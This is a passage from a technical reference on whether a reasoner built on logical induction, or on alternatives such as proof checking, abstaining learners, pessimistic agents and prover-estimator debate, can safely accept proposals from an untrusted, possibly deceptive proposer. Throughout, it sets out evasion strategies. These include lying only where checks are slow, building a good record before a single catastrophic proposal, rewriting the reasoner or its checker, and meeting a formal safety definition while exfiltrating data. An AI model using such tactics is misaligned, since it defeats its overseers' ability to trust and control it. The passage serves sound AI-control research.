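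The remedy lowers the price of only the claims the proposer submits. Of the other 999 claims, 990 are true, so each should still cost about 99 cents, and the reasoner can act on them if someone more trustworthy submits them.

A proposer can also escape a bad record if it can return every day under a new name. The reasoner could instead assign a probability to the sentence "today's claim is true, whoever submitted it", but honest proposers would then be judged partly on the dishonest ones' records.

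### A proposer that mixes true and false claims

Suppose a more careful proposer submits a false claim on only one day in a hundred, and no fast algorithm can predict which days. The sentences qₙ are then pseudorandom with frequency 0.99, so their prices approach 99 cents. Seeing the day's proposal doesn't help the traders, because their only evidence about claim 417 is that 99 per cent of this proposer's claims are true. Its price stays near 99 cents, and the rule accepts it.

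With a threshold of 98 per cent, the proposer can keep its share of false claims anywhere below 2 per cent and still expect the rule to accept nearly everything in the long run. If half its claims are false, the price settles near 50 cents and the rule rejects true and false claims alike. Pricing the record reduces the rate of false acceptances from 100 per cent to roughly the 2 per cent that the threshold allows.

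The proposer also can't concentrate its false claims wherever it likes. Suppose it is honest about small software changes but not large ones, and a fast program can tell the two apart. A trader that sold only the claims about large changes would profit, so the price of those claims would fall.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a more general version of their theorem, in which the frequency can vary from day to day and even depend on the prices. If a proposer submits false claims at random on 1% of weekdays and half of Sundays, the price eventually settles at about 99 cents on weekdays and 50 cents on Sundays. To keep the price above the threshold everywhere, the proposer has to keep false claims rare in every recurring category that the traders can recognise.

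The proposer can still exploit differences between cases that the traders can't see. If only it can foresee which mistakes would do the most damage, it can save its false claims for those cases, because the price reflects how often it submits false claims, not how much harm they do.

### Hardy, Ramanujan and a hostile source

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate provability induction with the mathematicians G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan. Ramanujan stands for an algorithm that produces mathematical facts by heuristics, without proofs, and Hardy stands for the reasoner, who checks them by slow deduction. After Hardy has verified enough of Ramanujan's claims, he begins to trust the rest, including claims whose proofs are far too long for him to find. If qₙ is the sentence "the nth result that Ramanujan sends is true", this works even if no fast program could carry out Ramanujan's methods.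 A reasoner learns to distrust a bad proposer by the same process.

The real Hardy had to decide whether to take Ramanujan seriously before Ramanujan had much of a record. According to Magzter's *The Man Behind the Mathematician*, Hardy took the first letter for some kind of fraud when it arrived in January 1913 and tossed it aside. That evening he went through the theorems with his colleague J. E. Littlewood, and by midnight they were convinced that the writer was a genius. Hardy later explained, in a remark quoted in notes on his book *Ramanujan*, that great mathematicians are more common than humbugs of such incredible skill.

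That is an argument from base rates. A genius and a sufficiently skilled fraud might have sent the same letter, so Hardy asked which was rarer. The argument worked because almost nobody who could invent such theorems would have used that skill to deceive him. It gives no reassurance about a powerful search process that nobody has found a reason to trust, because we already assume the process has the skill and don't know what it is using it for.

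A hostile source can also choose where to put its false claims. Ramanujan "made mistakes all the time" when he first arrived in England, according to the mathematician Ken Ono, quoted in the magazine Plus, but he did not place them where Hardy was least likely to find them. The results Hardy managed to check were therefore a reasonable guide to the ones he could not. A hostile proposer can tell the truth about every claim that the reasoner can check within a week and submit false claims only where a check would take a century. If a fast program can tell the two kinds apart, traders can learn to price them separately, but only after some of the slow checks are finished. The proposer can also tell the truth until the claim that matters, and until then its record is as good as an honest source's.

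## Why does the guarantee not cover a single high-stakes acceptance?

A proposer that tells the truth until the claim that matters needs the reasoner to be wrong only once, and a logical inductor may be wrong on any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this in a theorem they call closure under finite perturbations. Take two sequences of prices that differ on only finitely many days. If one of them satisfies the logical induction criterion, so does the other. (The figures and worked examples in this section are this reference's own, and so are the arguments given without a source.)

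"Logical Induction" gives the example of setting every price to zero on the 23rd day. A trader could then buy a million shares of φ and a million of "not φ" for nothing. In every plausible world, one of the two sentences is true, so the trader is sure to gain a million dollars. The prices still satisfy the logical induction criterion, because the gain is finite and the opportunity lasts only one day.

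To prove the theorem, we take a trader that exploits the original prices and construct one that exploits the altered prices. The original trader may not work, because its orders can depend on prices from earlier days. It might, for instance, buy as many shares each day as the price of φ on day 1. If the alteration set that price to zero, it would never buy anything. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore copy the trader and give the copy "false reports" of earlier prices, replacing each reference in its formula to a price from the altered period with the original number. After that period, the copy places the same orders as the original trader, at the same prices. Their net worths then differ only by what each gained or lost earlier, which is at most some fixed sum. The original trader's winnings have a lower bound and no upper bound, and adding a fixed sum changes neither fact, so the copy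 exploits the altered prices.

An acceptance rule depends on the price on a single day. For any proposal, day and threshold, we can therefore change that one price in LIA's output to get either a logical inductor that accepts the proposal or one that rejects it. The same problem remains if we require a single algorithm to work for every deductive process. For example, an algorithm could copy LIA, except that the first time it has seen 10,000 sound proposals in a row, it prices the next one at a dollar. Whatever the proposer discloses, this algorithm departs from LIA on at most one day, so it satisfies the criterion relative to every deductive process.

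### Ten thousand sound proposals and one catastrophe

Suppose the reasoner accepts a proposal if the price of "this proposal is safe" is at least 99.9 cents, and the price is exactly 99.9 cents for 10,001 proposals in a row. The first 10,000 are sound, and each does one unit of good. The last one does a million units of harm. A trader who sells one share of "safe" every time loses a tenth of a cent on each sound proposal and gains 99.9 cents on the bad one.

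| | After 10,000 proposals | After 10,001 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted proposals that were safe | 100% | 99.99% |
| Sceptical trader's net worth | −$10.00 | −$9.00 |
| Average price minus share that were safe | −0.10 points | −0.09 points |
| Good done minus harm done (units) | 10,000 | −990,000 |

The trader loses 9 dollars overall, although it was right about the only proposal that mattered. Even after the catastrophe, the reasoner looks slightly too cautious, because it gave each claim a probability of 99.9 per cent and 99.99 per cent of the claims were true.

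Another trader has the date of the catastrophe written into its program and sells only on that day. If it sells one share, it gains 99.9 cents. If it risks a whole dollar, it can sell 1,000 shares and gain 999 dollars. Both gains are finite, so the trader does not exploit the reasoner. LIA's own limit on winnings is too high to help. For the twentieth trader with a budget of 1 dollar, it rules out only prices above about 99.99998 cents.

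The theorems on bias don't cover this trader's choice of day either, because they apply only to rules that never stop selecting claims.

### Betrayal after a good record

The reasoner in the example had good grounds for its confidence. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a run of successes, gives the next trial a probability of (s + 1)/(s + 2) after s successes and no failures, so 998 sound proposals are enough to reach 99.9 per cent. But the rule assumes that every proposal has the same chance of being sound, and a treacherous proposer chooses when to fail. To gain the reasoner's trust, it does 998 units of good, which is little compared with the million units of harm it may want to do.

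An honest proposer could make the same first 10,000 proposals and the same disclosures as this one. LIA calculates each day's prices from the disclosures so far, so both proposers would face the same prices over those 10,000 days. Their proposals differ on day 10,001, but the difference affects the price only if some trader can recognise it and has enough money to bet on it. This proposer has not betrayed anyone before, so no trader has yet earned anything by spotting its betrayals.

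Under provability induction, the reasoner comes to trust a list of theorems that a fast program can write out. This doesn't rule out the reasoner trusting a false claim on a single day, because prices still approach a dollar when one claim on the list is false. A fast program could write out the same list with "1 + 1 = 2" in place of the false claim, and by the theorem the prices for the new list would approach a dollar. Since the two lists differ on only one day, the prices for the original list approach a dollar too. The reasoner must therefore come to trust the proposer again if the proposer is honest from then on.

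A good record also doesn't show that the reasoner has finished learning. The 10,000 correct acceptances could all have come before its prices became reliable. A reasoner that learned nothing and priced every proposal at a dollar would have accepted the same 10,000 proposals.

### Building the stakes into the bets

The criterion measures dollars won on shares, and a share of "this proposal is safe" is worth at most one dollar, whether the proposal would cause a typo or a national blackout. Making the bets as large as the harm would not solve this. Issuing shares worth a million dollars each would only change the unit of currency, and traders can already sell a million one-dollar shares. A bet of that size on one proposal can win at most a million dollars, so the winnings are still bounded.

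A better way to include the stakes is to weight the reasoner's errors by the harm they could do. Let sₙ be the harm that the nth proposal would do if it were unsafe, as a fraction of the largest possible harm. Let φₙ be the claim that the proposal is safe, and let tₙ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Garrabrant and colleagues have a theorem, unbiasedness from feedback, that then gives

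(s₁(P₁(φ₁) − t₁) + … + sₙ(Pₙ(φₙ) − tₙ)) / (s₁ + … + sₙ) → 0 as n grows.

The theorem requires that the weights add up to infinity and that a fast program can calculate them. A fast program must also be able to determine the outcome of each weighted claim before the next one is due.

Weighting errors by the harm they could do helps if harmful errors recur. Suppose that every hundredth proposal concerns a power grid and could do a million times as much harm as the others. The proposer is honest about the ordinary proposals and lies about every grid proposal. Pricing "safe" at 99 cents for every proposal would be right on a plain average, because 99 in 100 are safe. But nearly all the weight falls on the grid proposals, so the weighted average error would be about 0.99. By the theorem, this error must shrink to zero, so the price of "safe" for grid proposals has to fall toward zero.

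LIA's limit on winnings shows how fast this could happen. A trader that sells "safe" only for grid proposals, and reinvests its gains, multiplies its money by 1,000 whenever a proposal priced at 99.9 cents fails. If the trader is twentieth in the list and has a budget of 1 dollar, the limit allows two such failures but not three. This is an optimistic case, and even two blackouts may be too many.

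Weighting the errors helps much less when there is only one catastrophe. If the catastrophe is proposal 10,001, with a weight of 1, and every other proposal has a weight of one millionth, the weighted average error jumps to about 0.99 when the catastrophe happens. But the ordinary proposals keep adding to the total weight, and after a billion of them the catastrophe contributes only about 0.001 to the average. The theorem allows any single error, however large its weight, because the average can still go to zero afterwards. If the ordinary proposals had no weight, the weights would add up to 1 and the theorem wouldn't apply.

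The guarantee also applies only if the harm has a maximum. Garrabrant and colleagues extend their theorems to bets on combinations of sentences, but only when one fixed bound limits the size of every combination in the sequence. If each new proposal could do twice as much harm as the last, bets in proportion to the harm would eventually exceed any such bound.

One could instead put the stakes into the acceptance rule. If a safe proposal does one unit of good and an unsafe one does a million units of harm, accepting has a positive expected value only when the probability of "safe" exceeds

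1,000,000 / 1,000,001 ≈ 0.999999.

The 99.9 per cent threshold was therefore far too low for these stakes. But the new threshold helps only if the price is accurate to about one part in a million on the day of the decision, and a logical inductor may still price the catastrophic proposal at a full dollar.

### When there is no later day

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that a logical inductor may jump to conclusions. For instance, it might be certain for a while that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four, but "it always corrects these errors". This is reassuring when only a belief is at stake, since the reasoner can revise its probability the next day. After a catastrophic acceptance, the same correction lowers the probability of "proposal 10,001 was safe" to zero but does not undo the harm.

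The correction also assumes that the reasoner is still running. If proposal 10,001 rewrites the reasoner itself, then from the next day on the prices come from a program that the proposer wrote, which need not be a logical inductor. The rewrite might also replace the trusted checker, which would let the proposer pass off false results as proved.

The definition of exploitation covers an infinite sequence of days, so prices that stop on day 10,001 neither satisfy nor violate the criterion. Any finite sequence of prices becomes a logical inductor if it continues with LIA's prices from the next day on. A reasoner with a known last day could therefore set all its prices at random without violating the criterion.

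### Outcomes the reasoner never sees

So far we have assumed that the reasoner learns how every proposal turned out. In practice it may learn this only about the proposals it accepts, as a bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it makes the loan. If no proof is available either, the deductive process never settles whether a rejected proposal was safe. The reasoner then discovers that it was too trusting when an accepted proposal does harm, but it may never discover that it was too suspicious of one it rejected.

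Suppose the reasoner accepts ten proposals of a new kind and one of them fails harmlessly. The price of "safe" for that kind falls to 90 cents, which is below the threshold, so the reasoner rejects every later proposal of the kind. If those would all have been safe, a trader that knew this could buy shares at 90 cents every day. But nothing would ever settle the claims, so the trader's possible losses would grow without limit and its purchases would not count as exploitation. A proposer could use this against its competitors by submitting a proposal that fails harmlessly, so that the reasoner rejects a kind it would do well to accept.

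Making bets conditional on acceptance doesn't solve the problem, though Garrabrant and colleagues use conditional bets, which they describe as conditional contracts, in a proof about adding axioms to a theory. Suppose the reasoner prices "I will accept this proposal" at 1 cent and "I will accept it and it is safe" at 0.2 cents. These prices imply a 20 per cent chance that the proposal is safe if accepted. A trader that knows the chance is higher buys one share of the second sentence and sells a fifth of a share of the first, which costs nothing overall. If the reasoner accepts and the proposal is safe, the trader gains 80 cents. If the reasoner rejects, both sentences are false and the trader gains nothing. Because the low price causes the reasoner to reject, the trader never profits and the price can stay wrong.

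In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) explain that an agent cannot simply maximise expected utility using a logical inductor's probabilities, because of difficulties with such counterfactual claims. Choosing at random some of the time would address this, but they don't think a theory of rationality should require it. For an acceptance rule, it would mean accepting some proposals that the reasoner believes to be dangerous. If the rule accepted one in a thousand of the proposals it would otherwise reject, it would accept ten out of 10,000 as experiments.

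The order of proofs may affect an agent's actions as well as its beliefs, according to a conjecture in a forum post about agents that use a logical inductor to make choices. In the standard example, the agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Once someone proves that taking the ten yields ten dollars, LIA's budgets no longer restrict purchases of that claim, because the buyer cannot lose in any plausible world. One trader can then place an order large enough to overwhelm every bet against taking the ten, so the proof helps to bring about the action. The writer strongly suspects that a suitable order of proofs could make any given logical inductor settle on either bill, but does not prove it. If the conjecture is right, a proposer that controlled the order of proofs might be able to choose the agent's action without disclosing anything false.

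### Why learning would require dangerous tests

Oesterheld and colleagues offer a different theory for an agent that learns only from the options it takes. In each round t, the agent chooses from a finite set of options, estimates the chosen option's reward, and then receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what reward the other options would have given. The agent compares itself with a list of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit. Each hypothesis consists of a recommended option for every round and a promised reward hₜ for taking it.

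A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions. Its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. And if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have evidence for turning it down. The agent gets this evidence from tests, which are rounds in which it takes the option that the hypothesis recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum of

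rₜ − hₜ

over all the tests, and in the rounds where the agent turns the hypothesis down, this record must fall without limit. Since promises and rewards both lie between 0 and 1, one test can lower the record by at most 1. The agent therefore has to test the hypothesis infinitely often.

The requirement protects good options from bad luck, though it looks wasteful. Suppose one option always pays 0.5, while another pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. The second is better on average, but it has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying nothing ten times in a row. An agent that gave up on an option for good after ten failures could miss out on the better one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that their agents avoid this and in the long run earn at least the average reward of such an option, if a fast program can identify it and calculate that average.

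One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction in each round. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its savings if those are smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Each hypothesis also gets an allowance, which in one version is 1/(n × i²) in round n for the ith hypothesis on the list. The allowances shrink, but each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so one that has lost everything can save up until it wins again.

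Suppose that the first hypothesis on the list recommends accepting every proposal from a certain source and promises a reward of 1. In fact, every proposal is catastrophic and pays 0, while rejecting always pays 0.5. A rival hypothesis recommends rejection and bids 0.5. Each time the first hypothesis has saved slightly more than 0.5, it wins the auction, the agent accepts a catastrophic proposal, and the hypothesis loses its savings. The round number grows by a factor of about 1.65 between acceptances, so there are about nine acceptances between round 10,000 and round one million, and they never stop.

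The agent still meets both conditions, because the acceptances become so rare that their effect on the average reward vanishes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if one option is guaranteed to give a reward of at least 0.5 and a fast program can identify it, the agent's average reward is at least 0.5 in the long run. But rewards can't fall below 0, so a catastrophe reduces the agent's reward by at most one unit in one round. The agent is also myopic by design. It aims for the highest reward in the present round, regardless of the effect on later ones, so an acceptance that ended the sequence would count as one poor reward.

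The designer can postpone the tests by moving the hypothesis down the list. In tenth place it gets a hundredth of the allowance, and if it loses its savings in round 10,000, it can't win again until about round 5 × 10²⁵. But a hypothesis that recommends sound proposals would wait just as long in the same place. To treat them differently, the designer would have to know which one recommends sound proposals before running any tests.

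## What could protect a single acceptance?

The logical induction criterion limits what traders can win over endless days, which leaves any one day unprotected. To protect a single acceptance, a rule needs a guarantee that already holds on the day of the decision, even if that is the reasoner's first day. Some rules come with such a guarantee, but they refuse more proposals or assume more about the world. (Figures, worked examples and arguments without a named source are again this reference's own.)

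### Accepting only with a proof

The reasoner can ignore its probabilities and accept a proposal only after a trusted checker has verified a proof that it is safe, as in Fallenstein and Soares's suggester-verifier scheme. If the formal theory used for the proofs proves only true claims about safety, every accepted proposal is safe, regardless of the proposer's record, computing power or choice of lemmas.

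How far we must trust the theory depends on the form of the safety claim. Suppose "safe" means that a program never reaches a forbidden state. If the program does reach one, it does so at a definite step, and basic arithmetic can prove this by following the program that far. A theory that includes basic arithmetic and also proved the program safe would contradict itself, so the theory only has to be consistent for us to trust its proofs of "never" claims. A claim that the program will eventually hand back control needs more, because a consistent theory can prove that a search ends when it actually runs forever. For example, Peano arithmetic with the added false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" proves that a search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic ends.

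The formal definition of safety is more vulnerable than the theory. Suppose the designer defines a safe program as one that never writes to a file outside its own folder. A proposer that wants to steal the folder's contents can write a program that sends them over the network, and attach a valid proof that the program meets the definition. Adverse selection thus returns in another form, since the proposer can search for programs that meet the definition but not the designer's intention. For many tasks, nobody can write a definition at all. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the example of programming tasks specified partly in ordinary language and partly by unstated knowledge of the world, and assumes that translating such tasks for formal verification tools is impractical or impossible.

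The rule also rejects every sound proposal that lacks a proof. In the earlier example of 10,000 sound proposals followed by a catastrophe, suppose one sound proposal in a hundred comes with a proof. The rule then yields 100 units of good instead of 10,000, but it avoids the catastrophe.

### Abstaining until the hypotheses agree

In 2008 Li, Littman and Walsh proposed "knows what it knows" learning, a standard that allows a learner to abstain. Each day an input arrives, possibly chosen by an adversary. The learner either predicts the answer or replies "I don't know", and after such a reply it receives the correct answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction must be within ε of the truth. The number of abstentions must stay below a bound that grows only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. The standard assumes that one hypothesis in a class known to the learner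 in advance is true.

The simplest case has N hypotheses, each of which gives a definite verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", on every proposal. The learner keeps a list of the hypotheses that have never been wrong:

- If all the survivors give the same verdict on today's proposal, the learner adopts it.
- If they disagree, the learner abstains, finds out the answer and crosses off every hypothesis that got it wrong.

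The true hypothesis always stays on the list, so a unanimous verdict is always correct. Each abstention removes at least one hypothesis, so there can be at most N − 1 abstentions. With 1,000 hypotheses, the learner abstains at most 999 times and never makes a mistake, whatever the proposer submits and in whatever order.

A learner that followed the majority of the surviving hypotheses would never abstain. Each mistake would eliminate at least half of them, so with the same 1,000 hypotheses it could make at most nine mistakes. But the proposer could arrange for one of those mistakes to be the catastrophe. A learner that abstains whenever the survivors disagree avoids these mistakes, but it can need all 999 abstentions. Suppose the ith hypothesis is "every proposal is safe except number i", the last hypothesis is true, and the proposer submits the proposals in order, one a day. On each of the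 first 999 days, only one surviving hypothesis implies that the proposal is unsafe, so the learner abstains and eliminates only that hypothesis.

A learner gives up even more to guard against betrayal after a good record. Suppose its hypotheses are that a source always submits safe proposals and, for each day m up to one million, that the source submits only safe proposals before day m and only unsafe ones from then on. On each day before the betrayal, the learner has not ruled out the hypothesis that the betrayal starts that day, so it abstains. It never accepts the catastrophic proposal, but it also accepts none of the safe ones before it. If the only hypotheses were "always safe" and "always unsafe", the learner would abstain once and then accept everything, including the catastrophic proposal. To do better, it needs hypotheses about what the proposals contain.

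That the list includes the truth is a strong assumption when the claims are mathematical. For the earlier claims about remote digits of π, a list of fast rules would leave out the true one, and the rules on the list could then all agree on a wrong answer.

The bound on abstentions also requires a safe way to learn the answer, such as a slow proof or an expert review. If the only way to learn it is to accept the proposal, abstaining is no safer than accepting. Without answers, a learner still never accepts an unsafe proposal, because the true hypothesis remains on its list, but it may abstain on the same kind of proposal forever.

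When outcomes are partly random, even unlimited answers leave some risk. Suppose 1 per cent of proposals of some kind fail unpredictably. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 observed outcomes are enough to estimate the failure rate to within one percentage point with 99 per cent confidence, but the next proposal still has a 1 per cent chance of failing.

### Acting on the worst credible case

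An agent can also keep its probabilities but choose as if one of the worse possibilities were true. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that starts with a prior over many world-models, programs that predict the results of its actions, and updates it by Bayes' rule. Before acting, the agent lists the models from most to least probable, stopping once their total probability exceeds a fixed fraction β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the listed models.

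Suppose three models have probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 per cent. Accepting a proposal brings a reward of 0.9 in the first two and 0 in the third, while rejecting it brings 0.5 in all three. Accepting has the higher expected reward, at 0.882. With β = 0.95, the agent lists only the first two models and accepts. With β = 0.99, it must also list the third, so it rejects.

An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which is a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every policy has a worst-case value of zero. They prove that the probability of deferring falls to zero and that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's. Like most theorems about logical inductors, these results don't bound how long this takes.

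The safety theorem applies from the first day. Let E be an event that has never happened, such as a blackout caused by an accepted proposal. Cohen and Hutter imagine a twin of the true world-model that makes the same predictions until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. No evidence can separate the two models before E happens. If β is high enough, the twin stays on the agent's list, so any policy that is about to cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another policy or asks the mentor. With w standing for the twin's prior probability, their bound simplifies to

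chance that the agent ever causes E for the first time ≤ (1 − β) / w.

The agent can still fail if misleading evidence makes the true model, and with it the twin, look so improbable that the twin drops off the list. Cohen and Hutter limit this risk with a theorem about fair bets: the chance that the true model's probability ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. Otherwise, someone could profit on average by buying a share at a fair price and selling it once the price had risen c-fold.

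How useful the bound is depends on the prior. Suppose each extra bit in a model's description halves its prior probability, and the twin takes 20 bits. To keep the chance of causing E below one in a thousand, 1 − β must be less than about one billionth. If the twin takes 1,000 bits, 1 − β must be less than about 10⁻³⁰⁴, and the agent has to consider almost every model it can represent. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the true model starts with a high probability. This helps only partly, because the mentor's experience doesn't change the ratio of the twin's probability to the true model's.

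The designer does not need to know how to describe E, but the agent's class of models must contain both the true world, including the proposer, and the twin. A program must also be able to determine, within the time allowed to the models, whether an action would cause E. A proposer can therefore escape the guarantee with a flaw that would take a century of computing to find. The theorem also assumes an ideal Bayesian who can run every model, and Cohen and Hutter offer a practical algorithm only for very simple classes.

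This kind of caution does not distinguish harmful from useful novelty. The theorem covers the first successful self-rewrite as well as the first blackout, so the mentor tends to make the decisions that have no precedent. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor we can trust never to carry out a dangerous plan may still fail to recognise one, so asking an expert to approve the proposer's plan is riskier than asking the expert to act.

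For purely mathematical claims, we could apply the same idea to plausible worlds. A fully pessimistic reasoner would accept a proposal only if "safe" were true in every plausible world, which amounts to requiring that the disclosed theorems already prove the proposal safe.

### Questioning the proposer

A weak reasoner can sometimes test a much stronger proposer by asking questions whose answers the reasoner already knows. Suppose a proposer claims that two large networks are different, meaning that no relabeling of the points turns one into the other. The reasoner secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the networks, shuffles its labels, shows the result to the proposer and asks which network it came from. A powerful enough proposer can always tell if the networks differ, but if they are the same, any proposer can only guess, and its chance of passing 20 rounds is one in 1,048,576.

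This is an interactive proof. Its defining guarantee, soundness, is that no prover has more than a small probability of getting a false claim accepted. The guarantee covers each decision separately, even when the prover chooses the claim. But few practical safety questions have a structure that allows such a test.

Hammond and Adam-Day replace the hand-designed test with neural networks that learn how to question and answer each other. They tested several protocols on a small version of the network problem and on a task where language models check whether code meets its specification. They distinguish a verifier that is usually right from one that is hard to fool on any input. The second kind is needed when the proposer is untrusted, but training can measure the worst case only on the labelled examples it has. They also prove that an earlier protocol, in which the prover sends a single message,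 can have equilibria that are not valid proofs, so training the two networks until neither can improve does not establish soundness.

Prover-estimator debate developed from older forms of debate between AI systems, in which one debater breaks an argument into steps and the other picks a step to attack. Beth Barnes's 2020 post *Debate update* reports that dishonest debaters could often construct arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a number x that is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that x is not prime. The dishonest debater says x is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. To refute a specific claim, the honest debater would have to factor x.

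In the newer version, the honest side only has to express its uncertainty. The full protocol works like this:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability p that the answer is yes.
2. The prover declares p too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for all the combinations of true and false subclaims, and a trusted random draw selects one combination.
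4. The prover receives a payment based on the gap between p and the verdict that the drawn combination implies for the claim. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.
5. The prover picks a subclaim for the next round, where the estimator's probability for it becomes the new p. After the last round, a human judges the remaining claim.

With v equal to 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 otherwise, the payment is

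stake × s × (v − p),

where s is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right".

This has the same form as a trader's order for shares of the claim at price p, where declaring the price too low amounts to buying and declaring it too high to selling. Suppose the estimator gives the main claim 90 per cent, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60 per cent. A prover that says "too high" gains 0.3 of the stake on average, as a trader gains from incoherent prices.

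A trader's bets must change continuously with the price, but the prover's can change abruptly. The protocol can allow this because the correct answers are fixed in advance, so no subclaim can depend on its own price. The prover's bets also pay out within a set number of rounds, while a trader may have to wait indefinitely for a proof.

In the factoring example, suppose there are ten ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor, and the estimator gives each claim of "no factor here" a probability of 90 per cent. A prover that doesn't know which range contains the factor can pick one at random and say "too low". Nine times in ten it gains 0.1 of the stake, and one time in ten it loses 0.9, so on average it gains nothing. A prover that does know would pick the range with the factor, say "too high" and gain 0.9. The estimator is therefore safe only if the prover knows no more than the estimator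 does. When a commenter raised this point, Irving replied that the two sides should be the same or similar models, because the method needs an estimator that knows what the prover knows. An untrusted proposer that multiplied the primes itself would break this condition, because it would already know the factors.

### What the debate theorem promises

The main theorem compares the prover's average payoffs over questions drawn from a fixed distribution. For an argument with d levels of subclaims, an honest prover with a suitable argument earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on almost every question, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors. For any prover, however dishonest, some estimator of limited size holds its average payoff to

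(share of questions it answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

The designer can make η smaller by allowing a larger estimator, whose size grows in proportion to 1/η².

This protects a single acceptance very poorly. If ρ = 4 and d = 5, an honest prover is guaranteed only 1/4096 of the payoff scale, and a prover that lies on one question in 10,001 gives up about one part in 41 million of that scale. For the theorem to make that lie unprofitable, η would have to be even smaller, so 1/η² would exceed 10¹⁵. Even then, the theorem would discourage the lie but would not detect it if it happened. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold on average, not for every question. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, claims that debate with continued training makes a system's goals good enough only "in low-stakes contexts".

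The sensitivity ρ also limits which true arguments can win. An argument is ρ-stable if the main claim has at most a ρ × ε chance of coming out wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being misjudged. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For a proof with ten steps that must all be correct, ρ is 10, because the steps' chances of error can add up.

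Barnes objected that the 2025 version's stability condition ruled out proofs and any other argument in which errors accumulate. The July 2026 revision changed the definition, after three new co-authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem. Under the new definition, an argument with q subclaims at each level has a ρ of at most q, so proofs are no longer excluded outright. But with ten subclaims and d = 5, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff falls from 1/4096 to 1/1,000,000. The bound on the estimator's size also contains a factor of 2³𐞥, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might require machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest.

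Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that a claim has a stable argument if enough independent evidence supports it. They ask whether a human judge could tell that the evidence is independent. This is a serious difficulty when the proposer is untrusted, since ten test reports might all rely on one faulty instrument. In the comments, Barnes argued that the protocol still doesn't solve the original problem. One can always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might hide a flaw, but the aim was to recognise the honest ones. Another commenter asked what would happen if human judges were consistently biased, and Irving agreed that this could defeat the method.

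An early experiment did not get far enough to test the theorem. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to debate questions about long passages of text, and a larger model judged the final subclaims. In the main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover barely changed during training, and its subclaims often had little to do with the original question. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way these models learn, but do not consider the theory refuted. Their debates were shallow and contained no deliberately hidden flaws, so the results show that training is difficult but don't show how the protocol handles a skilled deceiver.

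The table compares what each approach offers a reasoner that must decide about one proposal today.

| Approach | Main assumptions | Guarantee for one decision | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-only acceptance | Sound theory; correct formal definition of safety | An accepted proposal is safe as defined | Loses good proposals that have no proof |
| Abstaining learner, finite class | True hypothesis is on the list; verdicts are definite | A unanimous verdict is correct | Up to N − 1 abstentions, each needing a safe way to find the answer |
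| Pessimistic agent | True world is in the model class; mentor is safe | Chance of ever causing a new catastrophe is at most (1 − β)/w | Impractical computation; little novelty without the mentor |
| Prover-estimator debate | Estimator knows what the prover knows; human judgement is reliable; honest arguments are stable | None for a particular question; honesty pays on average | Many training debates; rejects some true but fragile arguments |
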